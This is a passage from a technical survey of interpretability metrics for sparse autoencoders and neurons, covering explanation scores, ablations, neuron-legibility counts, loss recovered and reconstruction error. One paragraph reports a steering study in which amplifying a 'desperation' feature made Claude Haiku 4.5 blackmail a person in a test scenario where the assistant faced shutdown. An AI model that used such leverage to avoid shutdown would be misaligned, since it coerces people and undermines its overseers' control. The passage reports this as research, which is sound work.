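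The difference comes from the later features each one connects to. Feature A mainly connects to features for hexadecimal color codes, such as #6dbe5b in a web page's styling. Feature B connects to features for naming colors in many languages, including one that makes the model output "green".

Feature A can affect the model's answers. Goel and colleagues guessed from its connections that it would matter for a question about color codes, so they asked for the hex value of green. This time, suppressing Feature A changed the answer, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). So "green" was too broad a description, and the question about grass was the wrong test of the feature's effect. Feature A would score near zero on an importance measure based only on everyday questions, but might score much higher on one based on web code.

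To test the approach more widely, they collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike, but suppressing only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates by how likely each was to be that feature. If it put the right feature in position $r$ out of $n$, the normalized rank is

$$\frac{r-1}{n-1},$$

which is 0 for a perfect answer and 0.5 on average for a random order.

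| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and the output tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Examples and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, a random order would put the right feature in position 2.5 on average. The results correspond to position 2.4 with activating examples alone and 2.1 with all the information. The examples were nearly useless for this task, and the connections helped only modestly. But Goel and colleagues chose groups of similar-looking features, so the test doesn't show how often descriptions mislead in general. With ten groups and no reported margins of error, the differences could also be partly chance. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

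*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) provides further evidence that information about a feature's effects predicts the results of interventions better than information about its activity. The paper compares two ways of predicting whether ablating a feature will raise or lower a measure of the model's output. One uses gradients, which estimate how the output responds to a small change in the feature. The other uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. Gradients predicted the direction correctly far more often than probes did.

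Goel and colleagues also examined features related to desperation. In their test, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail them. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of the candidate features had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Turning up that feature made the model blackmail the person, and turning up the others did not. The experiment shows what the feature can cause when turned up, but it doesn't show how much the feature affects the model's ordinary behavior, since Haiku normally refuses.

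### Clear features with no detectable effect

Feature A mattered on another prompt, but Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found features with clear meanings that had no effect in any of their tests. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, they trained small two-layer transformers on artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly, then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer.

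One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, as in "+ 3 5". To finish a sequence correctly, a model has to keep track of how many more expressions it needs. Menon and colleagues found a feature that is active exactly when one more is needed. They gave the model four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and ran each one three times, with the feature fixed at zero, at its maximum value and at the negative of that value. The model still produced the right number of expressions all twelve times.

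Menon and colleagues also studied a small fragment of English in which only a noun can follow an adjective. One feature was active only on adjectives, so changing it should have affected the next word. They fixed it at values from strongly negative to strongly positive while the model wrote sentences, but neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed.

These are the clearest examples of what the critics describe, but the model still counted correctly. In these experiments, its second layer received only the SAE's reconstruction of the first layer's output, so the information it needed must have reached it through other features. This feature was therefore unnecessary, even though the model needed the count.

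Menon and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing how the SAE is trained. Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the feature activations for two tokens and $g(l)$ the model's output when it continues from activations $l$. They added a penalty on the squared difference between

$$g\big(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\, g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(l_2),$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty is small when mixing the features of two tokens mixes the outputs in the same proportion. With this training, fixing the adjective feature did change the mix of parts of speech as expected, although many sentences became ungrammatical once the mix had shifted much.

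The new method found such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which in this grammar can be followed by the same words wherever they appear. It found none for nouns, which can be followed by different words depending on whether they are subjects or objects. It also failed on the languages that require counting. Menon and colleagues explain that the penalty favors features with a roughly linear effect on the output. Selecting features for their causal effect can therefore also favor simple ones.

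They expect similar problems in large language models, but acknowledge that natural language may bring complications that their small artificial languages don't have.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared entries of two SAEs with 22 known features. It measured how closely each entry's direction matched the true one, and divided the effect of ablating the entry on its target by the effect on everything else. Entries that matched better tended to have more specific effects, with a correlation of 0.657 between the match and the logarithm of this ratio. But one of the SAEs was deliberately bad, and pooling it with a good one probably accounts for some of the correlation.

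Two entries in the good SAE were exceptions. They matched their features almost perfectly, but ablating them had no effect because they were inactive when the features were present. An explanation score would probably reveal this failure, since it depends on when an entry is active and not on its direction.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for a feature's function in the model's weights instead of collecting text that activates it. When a feature is active, it adds its direction $d$ to the model's activations. Multiplying that direction by the matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, gives the tokens that the feature promotes:

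$$\ell = \mathrm{Norm}(d)\,W_U.$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's own rescaling step. A feature counts as *semantic* if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models are semantic by this test. The share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer.

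An ablation experiment then checked the predictions. In each layer tested in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, it paired each of 100 semantic features with a non-semantic feature of the same strength that was active at the same position. Ablating the semantic feature had the larger effect on the score of its associated token in 88% to 100% of pairs. Depending on the layer, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic features.

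This is evidence that features with simple meanings have some effect on what the model does. But the test measures only the kind of effect that semantic features should have, so it isn't evidence that they matter more overall. A non-semantic feature could have a large effect that the test doesn't measure.

One such effect is on attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses at each position. A feature can change which tokens a position attends to (through its *query*) or how strongly other positions attend to it (through its *key*). Liu and Deng calculated from the weights how strongly each feature contributes to the next layer's attention. They also ablated features that looked specialized for this. For queries, the effect on attention was typically at least 43 times that of ablating a matched feature, and for keys, at least 9 times.

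In most layers of both Gemma models, non-semantic features were more involved in attention than semantic ones. In most layers of Llama, they were also more involved than features that promote particular output tokens. But in Llama's early layers, features that recognize particular input tokens could be more involved than non-semantic ones.

The Gemma result supports the claim that simple units matter less, but only in the limited sense that features linked to a clear set of tokens do less to direct attention. The two groups also overlap a good deal, and the comparison uses raw scores calculated from the weights, not ablation. Attention depends only on how a query's scores differ from one another, so a high raw score doesn't guarantee a large influence. A semantic feature may also contribute to the output directly, without affecting attention.

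A "semantic" feature also isn't necessarily "well explained" in the usual sense. The "reputation" feature would probably count as semantic because it promotes a coherent set of words, but its detection score was only 0.6. So Liu and Deng's results don't test whether explanation scores predict importance.

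## What does a count of explained units leave out?

A claim such as "90% of this network's neurons are interpretable" depends on which units researchers include, how good an explanation has to be, and whether every unit counts equally. These choices can change the percentage a great deal even if nobody has learned anything new about the network. They also bear on the third part of the complaint, that averages and counts inflate the total by treating all units alike.

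### One study, two percentages

In 2023, OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 with an explanation score of at least 0.8. That was 0.3% of all 307,200 neurons, the largest possible denominator. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the explanation accounts for most of a neuron's behavior at its strongest activations. Since the score is a correlation, 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance.

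A looser standard gives a larger share. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) put the interpretable share in the same study at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. That would be about 5,200 neurons, five times as many. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had the original idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, according to OpenAI's list of contributions.

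The count also depends on who writes the explanations. GPT-4's were worse than people's, and scores rose when OpenAI had GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its explanations. A neuron below the threshold may therefore have a good explanation that GPT-4 didn't find. OpenAI called most of the high-scoring neurons uninteresting and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't explain well. This fits the critics' concern that the metric favors easy, unimportant parts of the network, although an interesting neuron is not necessarily causally important.

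Noise affects a count of high-scoring neurons more than an average score. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and half of their variance is noise (both assumptions are invented). If 1,000 of 307,200 neurons score above a threshold, only about 20 have true scores above it, so most of the 1,000 passed because of noise. The average score would be about the same with or without the noise.

### Which units enter the fraction?

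Studies of SAEs rarely count every feature, because some are never active on the test text and so can't get a score. How many features this removes depends on the text. Paulo and colleagues give these figures for Gemma 2 9B, each based on ten million tokens or a similar sample:

| Features in the SAE | Text | Length of each passage | Never active | Active only rarely (about 200 times or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
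| 131,000 | RedPajama | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 1,024 tokens | 5% | not given |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama | 256 tokens | not given | about 10% |

The Pile is closer to the text the SAE was trained on. Changing only the text can cut the share of features that never activate from 15% to 1%.

The share of dead features can be much higher in larger SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and called a feature dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. If a hypothetical 80% of the live features in the largest SAE had good explanations, they would make up only 28% of all its features.

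A count can reasonably leave out a feature that is never active, since it adds nothing to the SAE's reconstruction and ablating it changes nothing. But a rare feature can also be inactive throughout a sample. If its activations are independent, a feature that is active once per ten million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten million tokens. Leaving out every feature that is inactive in the sample therefore removes some working features, which are the ones for the rarest things in the text.

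Filtering also complicates comparisons between SAEs. For each token, *ScopeSAE* uses gradients to find the layer that most influences the next-token prediction, and trains an SAE on the activations from that layer. Yet its average interpretability score weights each feature in its filtered sample equally, whatever the feature's effect on the predictions.

Suppose two SAEs each have 10,000 features. In the first, 4,000 features pass the filter, with a mean score of 0.80. In the second, 9,000 pass, with a mean of 0.75. The first has the higher mean, even though the second has more than twice as many features with a usable description. ScopeSAE also reports how many features are effective and how much of the dictionary the SAE uses, which helps readers notice such cases.

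### Splitting one concept into many

A network's design fixes its number of neurons, but the researcher chooses the number of SAE features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the same 512 neurons into as few as 512 and as many as 131,072 features.

A single feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The model was the same each time, so the extra features do not reflect any more information about San Francisco in the model.

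Splitting features can raise the share that are explained without explaining anything that was previously obscure. Suppose a dictionary has 20 features, ten of them explained, including one for San Francisco. If eleven explained features replace that one and nothing else changes, coverage rises from 50% to 67% (20 of 30 features), but the same ten features remain unexplained.

Weighting by importance removes this effect if the new features divide the old one's importance among them. If each of the original 20 features has an importance of 1 and each of the eleven new ones has an importance of 1/11, the explained features hold 10 of the 20 units of importance both before and after the split.

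Sometimes a larger dictionary improves understanding. Knowing which of eleven San Francisco features is active may help to explain an output that the broad feature couldn't explain. Splitting an unexplained feature into pieces that people can describe is a clear gain. Larger SAEs also find new things, such as a group of earthquake features that appeared in the two larger dictionaries but had no counterpart nearby in the smallest one. The number of explained features rises in all these cases, so it can't show on its own how much of the increase is new understanding.

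### Does every concept have a feature?

Even if every feature in an SAE had a perfect explanation, the SAE might have no feature for some concepts the model has learned. Templeton and colleagues tested for this by starting from a list of concepts instead of a list of features.

They gave Sonnet a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. For example, an explanation about mid-century physicists, *especially* Feynman, would just pass, but one about mid-century physicists such as Feynman would fail.

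Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the SAE with 34 million features.

They then tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest SAE, which had about 12 million live features, that was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

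This result has a mixed bearing on the complaint. The missing concepts are rare, and if importance means the effect on average loss, a rare concept usually matters little. In that sense the SAE leaves out the less important concepts, not the more important ones. But there may be a great many rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible link to Zipf's law, by which the $r$-th most common item appears in proportion to $1/r$. If a model knew a billion concepts that followed this law exactly, the share of all mentions that belongs to the 12 million most common would be

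$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{1.2\times10^7} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{10^9} 1/r} \approx \frac{16.9}{21.3} \approx 79\%.$$

Those 12 million concepts would give 1.2% coverage if every concept counted once and 79% if each counted in proportion to its mentions. The plain count understates coverage here because the covered concepts are the common ones.

An SAE's reconstruction can still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The test can also miss a feature that exists but has a poor explanation, or one that ranks sixth. Because the SAEs' training text resembled Sonnet's own, Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept has to be common in the model's training data or only in the SAE's to get its own feature.

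The test also covers only concepts that somebody thought to look for, such as boroughs and vegetables, which have names. For the frequency analysis, the researchers chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. A list like this will leave out any concept a model uses that people have no word for.

### Networks in which nearly every neuron is legible

If researchers could explain nearly every unit, it would matter much less which ones are easiest to explain. Cammarata argues in an essay that researchers can already come close to explaining nearly every neuron without using an SAE.

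Its main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the early research on neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to network design, using the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small network has one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds of car.

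The percentage of units explained doesn't reflect how much there is to explain in a network. A small network and a large one could both reach 99%, although the large one makes many more distinctions and would take far more work to describe.

How much these figures show depends on what counts as legible. In the strictest sense, a neuron is legible only if a description can predict its activation on any input. A much weaker standard requires only that the images that activate it most have an obvious theme. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people who could predict a neuron's response to extreme images did far worse on slightly less extreme ones. Cammarata presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis.

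He is more explicit about the standard for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. If a neuron's two poles are independent, both have one main job in only about 81% of neurons.

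Whether a neuron has "one main job" is also a matter of judgment. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread from one meaning to neighboring ones *recursive generalization* and doesn't regard it as an arbitrary mixture. A stricter judge could count two jobs, and a scorer given the description "the letters 'iy'" would miss "do it yourself". Another neuron responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of jobs depends on which activations the judge considers too weak to count. Cammarata acknowledges these problems and says he added a single figure because early reviewers wanted one.

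The rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 can't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become, because the model, the tools, the unit and the standard all changed too.

### Stricter tests of the same idea

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in another Qwen model and describe each one. Given a description, a judge could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison, as it is for SAE features.

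Their second, harder test ties a neuron's description to the neuron's effect. They removed a neuron and had the judge use its description to predict its activations token by token in the range where it is strongly active. Inserting the predicted activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the model depends more on a neuron's stronger activations, and that those are easier to describe precisely. This contradicts the complaint that the easy parts are unimportant, at least within a single neuron. It doesn't show whether the neurons that are easiest to describe matter more than others.

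Part of their evidence is that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This percentage also depends on which neurons are counted. The model is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that it sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, plus one shared group that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups, or 7.8%, and left the shared group intact. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group of researchers, inneratom-ai (2026), calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared group is included. When they instead ranked all the neurons together, they had to keep 12% to stay within the same limit on loss.

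They also measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The larger model looks simpler when measured by share, even though a full account of one of its predictions would involve about twenty times as many neurons.

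These measurements show how many neurons a model needs but not whether people can understand those neurons. The group plans a separate labeling study to test the 90% figure.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's Fellows program, make a theoretical argument for neurons. They judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps to produce "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix software with religion when judged by its inputs alone, but it has the same simple effect on the output in both cases. Its automated description leaves out this effect.

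Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each case is an occasion on which a neuron is active, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. A neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another, never both at once, and its description would still need to mention both.

The finding weakens a common objection to studying neurons. If a neuron adds only one concept at a time, a researcher can interpret what it does in a given case even if no short description covers all cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

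### Would near-total coverage be enough?

Let $u$ be the share of units that remain unexplained, and let their average importance be $k$ times the average for all units. The share of total importance that belongs to explained units is then

$$1 - uk.$$

If $u$ is zero, this is 100% however unevenly importance is distributed. Complete coverage would therefore end the worry that researchers have explained only the unimportant units. If Cammarata's 100% holds for a layer, and "legible" means that the descriptions are right, then researchers have left no unit in that layer unexplained.

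When the gap is small, the answer depends on $k$. If 3% of units are unexplained and they have average importance, explained units hold 97% of the total importance. If the unexplained units are ten times as important as average, explained units hold only 70%. Importance can be this concentrated for a single task. In the 2025 study of addition, a model solved 80% of the problems with only about 1% of its neurons active. But nothing in Cammarata's figures suggests that the unexplained poles are unusually important. Researchers could check by ablating those poles and an equal number of explained ones, which would take far less work than measuring every neuron in the model.

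At 0.3% coverage, as in OpenAI's count, the same formula allows the explained neurons to hold almost any share of the total importance, depending on which neurons are chosen. At 97% coverage, the unexplained neurons would need to be about 17 times as important as the average neuron to hold half of the total.

Counts of explained neurons leave out attention heads, so explaining every neuron would still not explain the whole network. A list of what each neuron does also doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one prediction.

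## Does recovering most of a model's loss mean that most of the model is explained?

Researchers who train SAEs usually report a figure that doesn't depend on counting features. They replace a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and record how much worse the model predicts. *Loss recovered* expresses the result as a share of the gap between a badly damaged model and the intact one:

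$$R = \frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than ablating the activations scores 0%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports 98.2% for an SAE that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. That score does not by itself show that the SAE explains nearly all of GPT-4.

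Unlike plain averages, loss recovered counts a feature only as far as the model needs it to predict well, so a thousand useless features can't raise the score. But the score depends heavily on how researchers damage the model, and it doesn't measure whether anyone understands the features.

### Choosing the damage

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, and the loss with the SAE in place is 3.3 (both invented). The score then depends on the third number:

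| Loss of the damaged model | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 / 7 | 96% |
| 6 | 2.7 / 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.7 / 1 | 70% |

The SAE is equally good in every row.

A common choice is to set all the activations at that layer to zero. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses this baseline, and so does *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Many SAEs work on the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Setting it to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed, so the damaged loss is very high and almost any SAE looks good by comparison.

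*SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the activations with their average instead. This usually increases the loss less, so the score is lower and more informative. But if every token gets the same average, the later layers still receive no information about the text, so with either baseline, a score of 0 corresponds to a model that can't use its input.

*How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* suggests reporting the loss that the SAE adds as a percentage of the loss that averaging adds. This is 100% minus the percentage of loss recovered, but it makes differences between SAEs that recover most of the loss easier to see. For example, an improvement from 98% to 99% recovered halves the added loss from 2% to 1%.

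A model's predictions can also change without changing its loss, because loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the intact model gives that token a probability of one half and gives the other half to one wrong token. If the model with the SAE gives the other half to a different wrong token, the loss is still 0.69. The change would show up in the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which Gao and colleagues also measure.

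### How much would a weaker model recover?

Critics object that most of the drop in loss comes from regularities that are easy to learn. Suppose again that the damaged loss is 10 and the original loss is 3.0. A predictor that knows only how common each token is might have a loss of 7, and one that also knows which token tends to follow which might have a loss of 5. They would recover 43% and 71% of the loss. A smaller language model with a loss of 3.3 would recover 96%, the same as the SAE, so everything the larger model can do that the smaller one can't is in the last 4%.

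Much of an SAE's dictionary seems to represent such regularities. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used type of SAE for GPT-2 reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They suspect the training text is responsible. Some short sequences appear in it more than a million times as often as others, so an SAE can reduce its average error most by reconstructing the frequent ones well.

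To separate this part of the work, Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table that supplies a fixed list of numbers for each token, whatever the context. The SAE's features then only had to reconstruct the rest. In three layers of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, they measured how much the SAE raised the loss, as a percentage of the original loss:

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | SAE with lookup table |
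|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so longer training might change the size of the difference. Still, a table that ignores context clearly improved the metric researchers use to judge how much of a model's behavior an SAE captures.

This supports the objection to loss recovered, but it weakens the claim that simple units matter less. If a table of single tokens lowers the loss this much, the identity of the current token is important to the model, at least when importance means the effect on average loss. Calling such features unimportant requires a different definition of importance.

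### The same loss as a cut in training compute

Gao and colleagues suggest measuring how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the original model has with the SAE in place. Their largest SAE had 16 million features and reconstructed GPT-4's activations five sixths of the way through the network. It recovers 98.2% of the loss when the baseline is zero, but GPT-4's loss with this SAE in place corresponded to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

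The two figures are so far apart because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Researchers often describe the relation with a power law,

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Solving for compute gives the equivalent share:

$$\frac{C_{\text{SAE}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-E}{L_{\text{original}}-E}\right)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

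Suppose the floor is 1.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.1 (invented values). If a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3, its new loss matches that of a model trained with $(1.5/1.2)^{-10}$, or about 11%, of the compute. For a weaker model on the same curve, a rise from 4.5 to 4.8 corresponds to about 35%. The same increase of 0.3 is therefore equivalent to losing a larger share of the training compute in a better model, which loss recovered doesn't show.

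The compute figure is sensitive to the curve, since an $\alpha$ of 0.15 would raise it from 11% to 23%. Estimating the curve requires a series of smaller models trained in the same way, which outside researchers often don't have.

The 10% compute figure also doesn't mean that the SAE captures 10% of GPT-4. Most of the compute in a large training run goes toward small improvements in loss, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do a lot. GPT-4 with slightly wrong activations may also fail at different things than a model with less training. Gao and colleagues used texts of only 64 tokens, which they say may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

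Both figures are for an SAE at a single layer. Following a computation through the network requires reconstructions at several layers, and their errors may add up.

### What the reconstruction misses

Researchers also report how close the reconstruction is to the original activations. One measure of this, *variance explained*, is 100% minus the squared error as a percentage of the activations' squared distance from their mean. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this measure can have the same problem as loss recovered does when the baseline is very damaged.

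In many language models, a few activations are enormously larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. As a result, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of all the variance. Let $w$ be that direction's share of the variance, $u_1$ the fraction the SAE fails to explain along it, and $u_{\text{rest}}$ the fraction it fails to explain everywhere else. Then

$$u_{\text{total}} = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_{\text{rest}}.$$

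The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $u_1$ was close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

Models use the huge activations along the dominant direction to control attention, and removing the weights that produce them can badly damage a model. But this one direction is easy to reconstruct, and reconstructing it well reveals little about the rest of the model's activations. The distortion is much smaller in the two Gemma 2 models tested, where the direction accounts for 70% and 78% of the variance.

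To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterward. In Qwen, this reduced the error outside the direction by 33.9%. In models where one direction dominates, the new SAEs raised the loss by up to 44% less than ordinary SAEs did. But they still left a substantial part of the remaining variance unexplained.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what SAEs leave out. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they split each activation $x$ into three parts:

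$$x = \mathrm{SAE}(x) + Bx + n(x).$$

$B$ is the matrix that best predicts the SAE's error from the activation $x$, so $Bx$ is the *linear error* and the remainder, $n(x)$, is the *nonlinear error*. If the errors were random noise, $B$ would predict none of their variance, but it predicted between 15% and 72%, depending on the SAE. The errors also fell on predictable tokens, since large SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

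At a fixed number of active features per token, a larger dictionary reduced the linear error, presumably because the SAE learned features it had been missing. But the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, although it fell somewhat in other layers. If this trend continues, even a much larger SAE will leave part of the activations unreconstructed.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error mostly isn't made up of features the SAE has yet to learn. When they trained a new SAE on each kind of error, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error. Its features also scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear error may still contain some ordinary features.

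Critics would expect this error if SAEs captured a model's simple structure and missed its complicated structure. To test whether it also matters more than the error that a larger dictionary could remove, Engels and colleagues added each kind of error back to the reconstruction and measured how much the loss improved. Both kinds improved it roughly in proportion to their size. The part that SAEs seem unable to learn therefore matters to the model, but no more for its size than the part a larger dictionary could learn.

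In a 2024 experiment cited by Engels and colleagues, Gurnee moved GPT-2 small's activations in random directions, by the same distance as the SAE's error. The SAE's error raised the loss two to four times as much as these random changes did, which suggested that SAEs were losing something especially important.

Later experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim weakened that conclusion. When they moved activations along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction, the gap disappeared. This is probably because a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space mostly points along changes that never occur in practice, so later layers have little need to respond to them, while the model does have to respond to differences between real activations. An SAE's error thus seems to do about as much harm as changing part of what the activation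 represents, which is worse than adding random noise but not unusually bad.

### Reconstructed features that nobody can explain

A perfect reconstruction can leave a model unexplained. If researchers replaced the activations with an exact copy, they would recover 100% of the loss and learn nothing about the model. Gao and colleagues give a less trivial example, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary that uses only one feature per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own dictionary entry, but the entries would have no useful structure.

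Loss recovered therefore measures only one of the two gaps between a model and an explanation of it. It measures the gap between the model's activations and the SAE's reconstruction, but not the gap between the SAE's features and what people can say about them.

Gao and colleagues measured both together by using descriptions to predict each feature's activations, building a reconstruction from the predicted values, and running the model on it. If this raised the loss in the earlier example from 3.3 to 5.0, the first gap would be 0.3 and the second 1.7. With a damaged loss of 10, the SAE would recover 96% but the descriptions only 71%, no more than the predictor that used only which token tends to follow which.

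They tried this on GPT-2 small with automatically generated descriptions, each a set of short token patterns in which some positions can be any token. The descriptions preserved more of the model's performance than an account based on pairs of tokens did. That account is easy to beat, but the descriptions can express only very simple patterns, and better descriptions might close much of the second gap. Tigges and colleagues' test on neurons, in which predicted activations undid 73% of the damage, similarly combined description and effect, although it removed one neuron at a time.

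Letting an SAE use more features per token improves its reconstruction of the activations, but Gao and colleagues found that token patterns then explain its features less well. A researcher who looks only at loss recovered would see an improvement.

The second gap can include *dense* features. Most SAE features are active on very few tokens, but dense features are active on between 10% and 50% of them, and people find these hard to interpret from their activations. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features are just a side effect of how SAEs learn. They removed the directions that the dense features span from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect, so the dense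 features seem to reflect something in the model.

Sun and colleagues identified several types of features. Some track how far the model is into a sentence or paragraph, and others promote next tokens that begin with a certain letter. Ablating one pair of features made the model's predictions more certain.

Another type of feature seems to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of these features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered with pairs like this one and had a language model judge which feature's examples the new text resembled. When the examples came from the same text, the result was undecided 2% to 5% of the time, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Any single description of such a feature would probably score badly, even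 though it has a clear effect within each text.

Dense features are few, so they hardly affect an unweighted average over features. In layer 25, 21 dense features promote tokens by their first letter. These are about a fifth of the layer's dense features, so there are about 105 in total, less than 1% of the dictionary. A uniform sample of 100 features would often contain none. But each dense feature is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so on average more than ten are active on each token.

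Sun and colleagues have explained less than half of the dense features they found. These features are hard to describe and take part in nearly every prediction, which fits the critics' complaint better than most of the evidence about SAEs. However, a feature can be active often without being important. Some features of the type linked to confidence had a negligible effect on confidence when ablated, and Sun and colleagues think some dense features may be noisy mixtures of ordinary ones.

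### Is the score still useful for comparing SAEs?

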